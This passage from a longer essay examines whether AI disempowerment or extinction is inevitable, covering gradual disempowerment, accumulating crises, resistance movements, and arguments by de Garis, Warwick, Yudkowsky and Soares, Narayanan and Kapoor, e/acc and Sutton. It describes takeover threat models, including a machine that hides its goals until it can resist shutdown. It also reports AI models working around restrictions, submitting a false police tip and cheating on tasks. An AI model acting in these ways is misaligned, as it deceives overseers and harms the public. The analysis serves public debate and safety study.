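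Dependence alone does not lead to this conclusion. Switching off a country's electricity would also kill many people, yet governments still decide where power stations go and how much they may pollute, and they can replace coal plants one at a time without cutting off the supply. People can steer a system they cannot live without if some of them understand it, so Kaczynski's conclusion depends on his claim about complexity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that dependence need not produce disempowerment. It counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it.

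Langdon Winner thought "determinism" was too strong a word for how people slide into new ways of life. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he preferred "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. People think of a technology as a tool they can pick up and put down, so they ask whether it works and seldom ask how it will change their lives. The people who design it are also rarely the ones who have to live with it. The Skolt Sámi took up the snowmobile in much this way. Winner's view is more hopeful than determinism because people can notice what is happening and change course, though a good deal depends on how far the change has gone by then.

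### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed modern version of the argument. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work people do in them.

They begin by asking why these institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the authors think the institutions' need for people matters more. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human work and thought.

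In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. If machines did the work better and more cheaply, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people wanted.

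Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI. A firm that waits for a person to approve each decision will lose business to one that lets an AI decide. Training an accountant takes years, but a firm can make as many copies of an AI as it can pay to run. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, and few such requirements apply to AI. Students avoid trades they expect to be automated, which leaves firms with fewer skilled people to hire. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that investors would ask why firms were putting money into human workers who would be less competitive.

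Workers could be doing unusually well shortly before employers stop needing them, so wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from work by two economists, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before machines have taken over the last task.

Governments have also depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and the authors fear that revenue from AI could have the same effect in many more countries. A ruler with a robot army would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft new laws and explain existing ones, and citizens might need AI to understand them.

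The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. This roughly limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. If AI systems came to produce, spread and consume most culture, an ideology could flourish while destroying the people who held it.

A small early example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. After a few lines of prompting, a model from another company would readily adopt the same character. Sydney did little harm, and it was mostly people who spread it, so the example shows only that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

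Healthy institutions might not be able to rescue failing ones. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Giving voters more power could protect them, but it would do little good if AI had come to shape what they believed. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Jan Kulveit, in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, complains that people who hear the argument expect the state to fix the economy, culture to fix the state, and the economy or the state to fix culture, although all three are losing their need for people at the same time.

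People could lose control this way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, as the bus company's program did. The loss doesn't require a hostile machine or a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

### Everyone, or everyone except the owners?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson objected, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that machines could take all the jobs without getting any of the money. If AIs earn no wages, the income goes to the people who own them. Even if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them. Davidson therefore expected power to concentrate in a few human hands. Kaczynski had also described this case, in which a tiny human elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else.

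Davidson also doubted that the elite would lose control in turn, as long as its machines did not have harmful goals of their own. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies, and he thought that with honest AI advisers to warn them, they should be able to reach an agreement before competition ruined them all.

In the discussion of Davidson's notes, the paper's authors replied that people can formally own something without really controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government raises or spends it. The paper itself cites the English landed aristocracy, who entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership would also be less secure if nobody needed human work. Someone who loses their savings today can get a job, but without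 jobs everyone would depend entirely on what they owned, like a pensioner with only a pension to live on.

Another participant pointed out that English kings were forced to give up power rather than simply drifting into powerlessness. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs yielded with less resistance because they had those examples in mind. If power usually changes hands this way, the process would be hard to miss, and the people losing power would probably fight back.

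Most people might not care much whether machines or fifty owners of machines ruled them, but they would have a better chance of regaining control from the owners, who could change their minds, quarrel or die.

Davidson saw an advantage in gradual change, because people could study the problem as it developed and get help from better AI. In his post on shell games, Kulveit answered that a large company or a government would have built that AI, after years in which weaker AI had already changed the institution's goals, so it would not be a loyal adviser that people ran themselves. Kulveit's argument is a good reason to work on the problem early, though it does not show that later efforts would fail.

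### Kasirzadeh's accumulating crises

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a catastrophe that builds slowly, but this one ends in collapse. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI wear society down until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have survived.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have made people doubt what they see and hear, criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators, and governments watch nearly everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too overwhelmed by their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

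In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, society might run very smoothly without responding to what people want, whereas in Kasirzadeh's it stops functioning. Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require a hostile machine either, but it includes many hostile humans, such as criminals and terrorists. Some of its dangers are easier to fight because engineers can secure a power grid against attackers, whereas they have no technical fix for a trend like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which every participant is behaving sensibly.

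Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly, but poor evidence that the world could not recover from one, because the same connections also carried vaccines.

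She compares her scenario to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. In 1869, the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog with its brain removed stayed in the warming water, but an intact frog tried to get out.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks that the people in both scenarios are far too passive. He calls the scenarios technologically deterministic because they include positive feedback, in which each change strengthens the next, but leave out negative feedback, in which a change prompts a response that counteracts it. For example, when a technology hurts people, they may change their minds about it, form a movement, and slow it down or stop it.

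He expects people whose jobs and investments depend on AI to defend it, and people who have lost work or independence to organise against it. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union's labour protections and welfare systems might reduce the harm, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that the whole world would drift in the same direction at the same speed.

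Jedlička's historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt its training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on its use. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

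The Luddites lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers suffered harsh punishments too, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. In 1830 some local magistrates had advised farmers to stop using them. This is good evidence for Jedlička's claim that resistance can work. It also fits Kulveit and colleagues' fear, since a government with automated courts and police would have no sympathetic magistrates.

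Jedlička exaggerates in claiming that both scenarios contain only positive feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that nobody yet knows when restraining feedback would stop containing a crisis. Her scenario also includes resistance, but the resistance makes matters worse. For example, when citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "Not necessarily", because companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. As remedies, they propose that researchers track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and that governments tax revenue from AI and require human oversight of critical decisions. They also propose that developers build AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests.

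The authors expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries would benefit from evading them, and they admit that nobody has a concrete plan that would work. But they write that it is "currently possible to intervene", so they are arguing about where present incentives lead if people do not change them, not that the outcome is inevitable.

Jedlička is right that neither scenario explains what successful resistance would look like, so readers can see how people might lose control but cannot judge how likely it is. The problem is more obvious in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which argues that delegation makes people less capable, that less capable people cannot challenge decisions, and that their loss of power then becomes irreversible. Any of these steps could fail. Airlines, for example, train pilots to fly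 by hand even though the autopilot does most of the flying.

Jedlička's own case has a similar gap. He shows that people often resist, but not that they resist early enough or usually win. He concedes that drift could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

### Delegation and resistance so far

AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. This shows that a company can rely on AI for much of its work, but not that it has lost control, because an engineer who decides what to build can remain in charge without typing any of the code. A better test would be whether the company could stop using AI in its own research for six weeks, and what it would lose by doing so. AI companies are probably a poor guide to how fast everyone else will delegate work to AI, because their employees know the technology best and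 have chosen to build it.

People can delegate comfort as well as work. Jedlička describes a 2026 study in which Nozawa and colleagues observed children at home with robots designed to offer warmth and touch. The robots could not talk, but the children formed strong bonds with them within days and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers.

The study suggests that attachment to a machine can form quickly, but not that machines will replace parents, and Jedlička says there is no conclusive evidence yet about long-term effects. He expects some people to defend machines they have grown fond of, and others to feel that the machines are limiting their freedom and rebel.

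Organised protests against AI exist, but Jedlička admits that they are too small to stop it from spreading. He thinks they could grow by combining with other grievances, such as anger about surveillance or censorship. He also argues that whether the public blames AI for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. A movement could therefore grow even where AI had taken few jobs. But it might also settle for compensation and leave companies free to delegate as much to AI as before.

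The Hollywood writers' strike is a stronger example of the negative feedback Jedlička has in mind, because the writers were objecting to the use of AI itself. But a strike puts pressure only on an employer who needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage as AI offers employers an alternative. The strike shows that workers could organise against AI in 2023, but they might not be able to do so effectively once studios have a cheaper replacement.

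None of this settles the dispute between Jedlička and Kulveit and colleagues, because both think that people can still change course at this stage. Governments and companies in 2026 still need people's work, taxes and cooperation. They disagree about what would happen once that need ended, and no strike or protest today can test that. A better test over the coming years would be whether people can still take back decision-making from an AI system when they dislike the results, and whether this gets harder as they delegate more. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's leverage will shrink, anyone who wants limits on delegation has a reason to seek them while employers and governments still need people.

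## Do warnings about superintelligence treat extinction as unavoidable?

"The machines will destroy us" may mean that people are going to build the machines and will not escape them, which is close to fatalism. It may also mean only that the machines will destroy us if people build them, which leaves open whether anyone will.

Hugo de Garis and Kevin Warwick, who both built the kind of machine they warned about, left people more choice than their reputation for fatalism suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the best-known recent warning, make the conditional claim that humanity will die out if anyone builds superintelligence.

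### De Garis's war

De Garis, an Australian researcher, designed artificial neural circuits that he hoped would grow into artificial brains. In an early version of his book *The Artilect War*, De Garis (2001) predicted that people would be able to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, of godlike intelligence this century. In a 2008 paper of the same name, he calculated that a brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal up to ten times a second. An asteroid-sized computer that stored one bit on each atom could process 10⁵² bits a second, a trillion trillion trillion times as many. He expected Moore's law to deliver one bit per atom by about 2020, but progress fell far short. He also admitted that speed alone would not make a machine intelligent.

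Hugo de Garis thought the prospect of "artilects", machines far more intelligent than humans, would split humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build them, and "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it. He thought the war between them would kill billions.

De Garis wrote in the book that the rise of such machines "seems unstoppable" unless a mass political movement opposes them. He reasoned that everyone would want clever household robots and that neither the United States nor China could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) called their rise "probably" inevitable but hoped that humanity would have the chance to stop it "if it so chooses". The 2008 paper lists among the Cosmists' arguments the claim that building artilects is inevitable "because we will choose to do it". This is a prediction about what people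 will want, and de Garis's own evidence counts against it, because his lecture audiences usually split about evenly when he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk.

De Garis could see no way to avoid the war. The Terrans would have to strike before artilects existed, and the Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. But a Terran who believed that nobody could stop the artilects would have no reason to attack. De Garis's gloomiest forecast therefore assumes that people can prevent the invention and will fight over whether to do so. He thought artilects might exterminate us, much as we swat mosquitoes, but he did not say they certainly would. He thought the only way to eliminate the risk was never to build them.

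The case that war is unavoidable is weak. De Garis predicted billions of deaths by extending a curve through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). But no war in the eighty years since has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also imagined the Terrans seizing control of a world government and then killing millions of Cosmists, but he did not explain why they could not use that control to close the laboratories instead.

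He kept building artificial brains because he thought there was plenty of time. He expected real progress to take at least fifty years, and the public to need only five or ten years to react once household machines showed signs of intelligence. If the machines went from those first signs to explosive growth in just a few years, he wrote, humans would have no time to organise a debate or a war among themselves. Machines that converse fluently arrived about twenty years later, so his reason for continuing now looks weak.

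He also had mixed feelings about being stopped, which may partly explain his pessimism about restraint. He called himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private, and wrote that never creating artilects would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species.

### Warwick's way out

Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, began more cautiously. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported that he told a scientific meeting a machine takeover was possible and that "It would be crazy to say it can't happen." Eighteen months later, when his book *March of the Machines* came out, Warwick (1997) wrote in *Come in humans, your time is up* that machines were "certain" to become more and more intelligent, and that once they matched us, we must be ready for "a life of slavery".

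Warwick gave two reasons why people could not switch the machines off. A country that switched off its automated defences would be at the mercy of an enemy that had not, and the internet was already too big and too useful for anyone to shut down. These arguments, from competition and lock-in, apply only after people have built the machines and come to rely on them.

Warwick also proposed ways to avoid this outcome. The publisher's description of his *March of the Machines* (1997) says he saw an urgent need for an "anti-proliferation treaty", which would be pointless if nothing could help. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he said he believed in "the doom and gloom" but thought people might keep up by connecting their brains to computers. He had an electronic capsule in his arm for nine days in 1998 and was planning a link to his nervous system. He called it "a race against time", which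 implies that people could win.

De Garis thought this idea naive, because it would work only if everyone upgraded at the same rate. He calculated that computing matter the size of a grain of sugar would have trillions of times the capacity of the brain it joined. Terrans would regard its owner as an "artilect in human disguise" and be just as frightened.

Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, complained that Warwick, de Garis and Moravec had confused what is possible with what is inevitable. Warwick assumed that intelligence brings power, but the cleverest people have seldom ruled societies. Whitby also asked why a robot would want to dominate anyone, which would take much effort, and suspected that the writers were projecting human motives onto machines.

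Andrew (1999), in a review of *In the Mind of the Machine*, the revised edition of Warwick's book, noted that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes his conclusion true almost by definition. Andrew also thought Warwick had the wrong conflict in mind, because rebel machines would face people aided by loyal machines, which made a takeover look rather less likely. But he worried that people can persist in a disastrous course even while nominally in control.

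In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, Whitby (2000) expected people to prevent a takeover by building in failsafes and keeping the final say for humans. He added, a little mischievously, that having technology implanted, as Kevin Warwick did, is one of the best ways to make sure it is always with you.

In *The possibility of robot domination*, Whitby discusses the social scientist Perri 6's argument that machines would need a vast and expensive stock of knowledge about the real world before they could take over. This obstacle reassured people at the time, but it has shrunk because developers have since found much of that knowledge on the internet. Whitby's question about motive is harder to dismiss, and anyone who argues that superintelligence would be lethal has to answer it.

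### Disaster if anyone builds it

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, but that governments can prevent this.

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence. This requires advanced chips, electricity and skilled engineers, so it depends on what companies and governments decide.
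2. The engineers grow the system instead of designing it. They choose the data and the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but they cannot read its aims from the numbers.
3. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently. Companies want this because an assistant that gives up at the first obstacle is not worth much.
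4. Its goals differ from the ones the engineers intended. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and we went on to invent contraception.
5. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere. The machine does not need to hate anyone. People die because it takes what they need to live, or because they might switch it off or build a rival.
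6. People lose the conflict. A beginner can't predict which moves a strong chess program will make, but can predict who will win.

The answer to Whitby, in the fifth step, is that nobody has to program a desire for power into the machine, because power is useful for nearly any other goal it might have.

De Garis had anticipated the second step. He used simulated evolution to produce his circuits and wrote that a builder who does this "loses any hope of having a full understanding" of the result. He therefore dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. But he concluded only that artilects might kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares go further because they think hardly any of the goals a machine could end up with are best served by keeping people alive and well.

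The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training will almost certainly produce a machine that doesn't care enough about people to spare them. Humans don't pursue exactly what evolution selected for, but most still love their children, so training might likewise produce a machine that cares about people imperfectly but enough. Even a little concern might save us, since sparing one planet would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a powerful mind would find substitutes for whatever its training had rewarded, much as people who evolved to like sugar invented sweeteners without calories. Their reply makes a bad outcome plausible but doesn't show that it is nearly certain.

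In this account, people have full agency over the first step. During training they still make choices, but they cannot see what those choices will produce. Agency passes to the machine once it can stop people from correcting it or switching it off. After that, no decision by a company, army or electorate makes any difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers get only one attempt at this transition. Bridge builders can learn from bridges that collapse, but a safety method tested on weaker systems has to work the first time it is used on one strong enough to resist. The transition might also be hard to notice, because a capable machine with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until the transition was over. People would therefore need to stop development some time beforehand, without knowing exactly how long they had.

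### Why this combination favours restraint

Of the four determinist claims, Yudkowsky and Soares accept built-in effects and lock-in in very strong forms. They think superintelligence would have the same effect whether its builder is kind or cruel, American or Chinese. But they deny that its invention is inevitable, and they think a treaty could relieve the competitive pressure to build it.

A little algebra shows why this makes restraint so attractive. Suppose that superintelligence, if somebody builds it, has a probability *q* of causing a disaster worth −*D*, and otherwise brings benefits worth *B*. If a campaign for restraint reduces the chance that anyone builds it by *s*, the campaign is worth

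*s* × [*qD* − (1 − *q*)*B*]

before subtracting its own costs. Here *s* represents how much control people have over the invention, and *q* how firmly disaster is built in.

If *s* is zero, the campaign is worth nothing, however dangerous the machines would be. If *q* is very low, the part in brackets may be negative, which would mean that stopping the machines does more harm than good. The case for restraint is strongest when both are high. When *q* is close to 1, the benefits hardly matter, because people would almost certainly not live to enjoy them.

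Restraint can be worthwhile even when disaster is far from certain. If the disaster would be ten times as bad as the benefits would be good, the part in brackets is positive once *q* exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Someone who finds the book's fourth step overstated could therefore still want to stop. But at 9 per cent there may be better options, such as ensuring the most careful developer goes first or spending more on safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares reject these as substitutes for stopping because they think no developer knows how to build the machine safely.

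### The charge of fatalism

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) call the narrative of MIRI's *The Problem* "explicitly fatalistic" and argue that it leaves people little agency. They compared it with the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harm AI does to marginalised people now. The comparison covered the future each manifesto describes, who wins and loses in it, the manifesto's view of science, and how much agency it leaves to humans.

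MIRI seems to treat extinction as avoidable, although some of the passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote sound fatalistic. *The Problem* states flatly that superintelligence "will be able to destroy us", and that keeping humans around is unlikely to be the most efficient solution to any problem it has. These sentences describe what would happen after somebody built superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev also report that MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development and sees a narrow window in which governments could act, which suggests that it thinks extinction can still be prevented.

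Oldenburg and Papyshev use the word "determinism" so broadly that it fits almost anyone who gives a warning. They apply it to DAIR too, because DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless people resist. They say all three groups think the future is predetermined if it is "left unchecked or unaltered", which means that people could alter it.

The charge fits the mood of these warnings better than their arguments. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, half-framed as an April Fool's joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He thought people would almost certainly fail to solve the problem, but he still urged them to improve the odds, so he was not claiming that effort makes no difference. A reader who came away feeling hopeless might miss that distinction.

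Oldenburg and Papyshev are more persuasive when they object that MIRI reduces the options to a global halt or extinction. That framing makes ordinary regulation look like a waste of time, even if it could reduce the danger or make a halt easier to agree on. They would prefer governments to monitor AI continuously and adjust the rules in response to the results. This is a sensible way to deal with mistakes people can recover from, but it does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the decisive mistake would leave nobody to adjust the rules.

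### Could slow adoption keep people in charge?

The main alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will be an agent in determining its own future. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Invention can be quick, but adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around small motors.

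Like Whitby, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. A machine gets power when people connect it to bank accounts, hospitals or weapons, and people can refuse to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI will have to prove itself in low-stakes work before anyone trusts it with more, so people should discover bad behaviour before it can do much harm. They would rely on audits, monitoring, limited permissions and circuit breakers, none of which requires knowing a machine's true goals. On this view, people could hand their agency to machines only gradually, through thousands of decisions about how to use AI, and they can make each decision more carefully.

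If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, those thousands of decisions are less reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that a superintelligence could do its damage before adoption begins. It would only need to be running in a laboratory, with enough access to the outside world to copy itself, earn money or deceive someone, so slow purchasing by hospitals would not prevent the damage.

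Critics also questioned whether adoption is slow. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and officials were already using chatbots at work, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. This is a good point about using AI for advice, but asking a chatbot a question is very different from giving it control of a hospital.

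In a guide to their essay that September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later, in a joint article with forecasters who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeover, they agreed that an AI able to do essentially everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and went into use soon. So their view is conditional too, and they expect people to keep control partly because they do not expect such a machine in the near future.

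Evidence from 2026 makes that expectation look less safe. METR found that the software tasks AI can complete have become much longer in less than two years. The economy has changed much less, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this gap between invention and adoption. But AI companies have adopted the technology quickly, with models now writing much of their code, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the trouble to start inside these companies.

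Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), one Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

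Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because people noticed a fault while it had done little harm and then restricted the models' access. But Anthropic took two months to detect the false tip and report it, and a more capable system could do a lot in that time. The incidents also lend some support to the book's third step, since a model that looks for a way round an obstacle is pursuing its task persistently, but they do not show that the model has harmful goals.

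Models also differ widely in how often they misbehave. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 8.0 and 62.8 per cent. This range suggests that developers can reduce cheating and that it is not simply built into the technology. The results are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a model clever enough to recognise a test could cheat less during it without being any more trustworthy.

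## Why do people who call AI inevitable urge others to build it?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent a machine that they think people can still choose not to build. Several prominent optimists urge people to build machines that they say will arrive anyway, which is harder to explain. Barnett and colleagues' essay arguing that the future of AI is already written ends with a recruitment notice: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers."

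These optimists disagree about how much of the future is fixed, and at least one of them denies that any of it is.

### Kelly's raindrops

In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly (2010), the first editor of *Wired*, described technology as a living, evolving organism with unconscious needs and tendencies. The claim is milder than it sounds, since he thinks that technology as a whole, which he calls the technium, drifts towards greater complexity, diversity and specialisation roughly as water runs downhill.

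In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly separates two senses of "inevitable". In the trivial sense, some tinkerer will eventually build a prototype of almost anything. In the stronger sense, people will come to use a technology widely, whatever passing fashions they follow. He applies the distinction to the picture phone, which AT&T showed at the New York World's Fair in 1964. It never had more than about 500 subscribers, and the company dropped it ten years later. When Kelly wrote his post, some 45 years after the fair, video calls were free but still uncommon, and he could not decide whether they had been inevitable.

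Video calls have since become routine, which supports his idea that an invention can keep coming back until conditions suit it, but also shows that an "inevitable" technology can arrive half a century late.

Kelly thinks three forces shape technology: the laws of physics and self-organisation, the momentum of past decisions, and free choice. Telephones were inevitable, he says, but the iPhone was not. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, he compares technology to raindrops falling in a valley: nobody can predict a drop's exact path, but it will go down. This closely resembles Mechanize's stream, but Kelly leaves people much more freedom. He thinks they choose the specifics, which matter a great deal, whereas Barnett and colleagues think even the choice between AI tools and AI workers is already settled.

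Kelly urges others to build AI partly because he believes that people need the right tools to use their talents. He argues that Mozart's gifts would have gone largely to waste if nobody had invented the piano, and that other children may be waiting for instruments that don't exist yet. He also told Smithsonian Magazine that prohibition doesn't work, and that people can steer a technology only by embracing it. These claims are hard to reconcile with his blog post, where he says that people may choose never to clone a human being even as cloning gets easier.

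A reviewer in American Scientist saw a tension between Kelly's view that technology's power to change us is overtaking our power to change it and his expectation that our choices will keep expanding. Kelly may be right that people will have more products to choose from, but they could still have less say over how technology as a whole develops.

### Andreessen's open future

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that the future is "open, not predetermined", and insists that people will always be the masters of technology. He also gives a long list of enemies who he thinks can hold technology back, and he blames some of them for stopping nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Andreessen says that Americans failed to build them but could do so now, "anytime we decide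 we want to".

Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in the manifesto anyway. They argue that Andreessen treats innovation and free markets as the only path to prosperity and dismisses every alternative in advance. This is a fair description of the manifesto, but believing that there is only one path to prosperity is different from predicting that people will take it. Of the four claims, Andreessen comes close to accepting the one about built-in effects, because he expects technology in a free market to do good whoever introduces it, but he denies that its invention is inevitable.

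The critics' charge better fits Andreessen's sentence urging people to propel technology deliberately "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", since a law like gravity works without anyone's help. But Kurzweil's law describes a trend that depends on people continuing to invest, so it makes sense for someone who likes the trend to help keep it going.

Andreessen thinks people can slow AI down, so he blames those who do for the results. He writes that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He counts the people AI would save but not any it might kill. Someone who thought the danger was serious could make the same accusation against him.

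### Thermodynamics and the market

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that took shape in 2022 and tries to ground this enthusiasm in physics. In *E/acc rising*, Michelle Santiago Cortés quotes its manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". The reasoning appears in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), from the blog of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as "Beff Jezos".

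The argument starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. The *Notes* infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. On this view, living things do this well and intelligent ones do it better. A capitalist economy is also a form of intelligence, because competition moves resources to the firms that use them well. E/acc's supporters want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. They have no special loyalty to biological life, and some of them expect intelligence to move into machines so it can spread to the stars.

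Thermodynamics does not support the advice to build AI. Every possible future obeys its laws, including one in which governments close the data centres, so we cannot use them to predict which future will happen. They are also of little use for predicting how fast a change will occur. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, for example, but it does not noticeably turn into graphite.

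The *Notes* also appeals to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness in a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. From this, the *Notes* concludes that regulators should leave people free to experiment, because control reduces variety. Free experimentation works well when people can survive the failures. If a thousand restaurants each try a different recipe, a bad one closes only the restaurant that served it. But the theorem gives no reason to try an experiment that could close every restaurant.

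Even if the universe favoured more intelligence, people would still need a reason to favour it too. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will soon be useful elsewhere in the ecosystem. A contributor to the online forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* says that supporters answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. That changes the subject from whether the future would be good to whether anyone can avoid it. The *Notes* also warns that too much regulation slows progress, so its supporters evidently believe that people can resist for a while.

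### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), believes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humanity. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
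3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first step contains Sutton's main assumption about choice, that people have a fair amount of control over their own lives and families but very little over the long-term future of humanity. This is a reasonable description of the world today, but his conclusion requires it to remain true for as long as the research takes. The last step relies on Warwick's assumption that intelligence brings power, which Whitby disputed.

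Sutton told Patel that people can still choose whether to regard their AI successors with pride, as offspring, or with horror, as strangers. He prefers pride because he sees the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, comparable to the beginning of life. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he said that if AI is the inevitable next step, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

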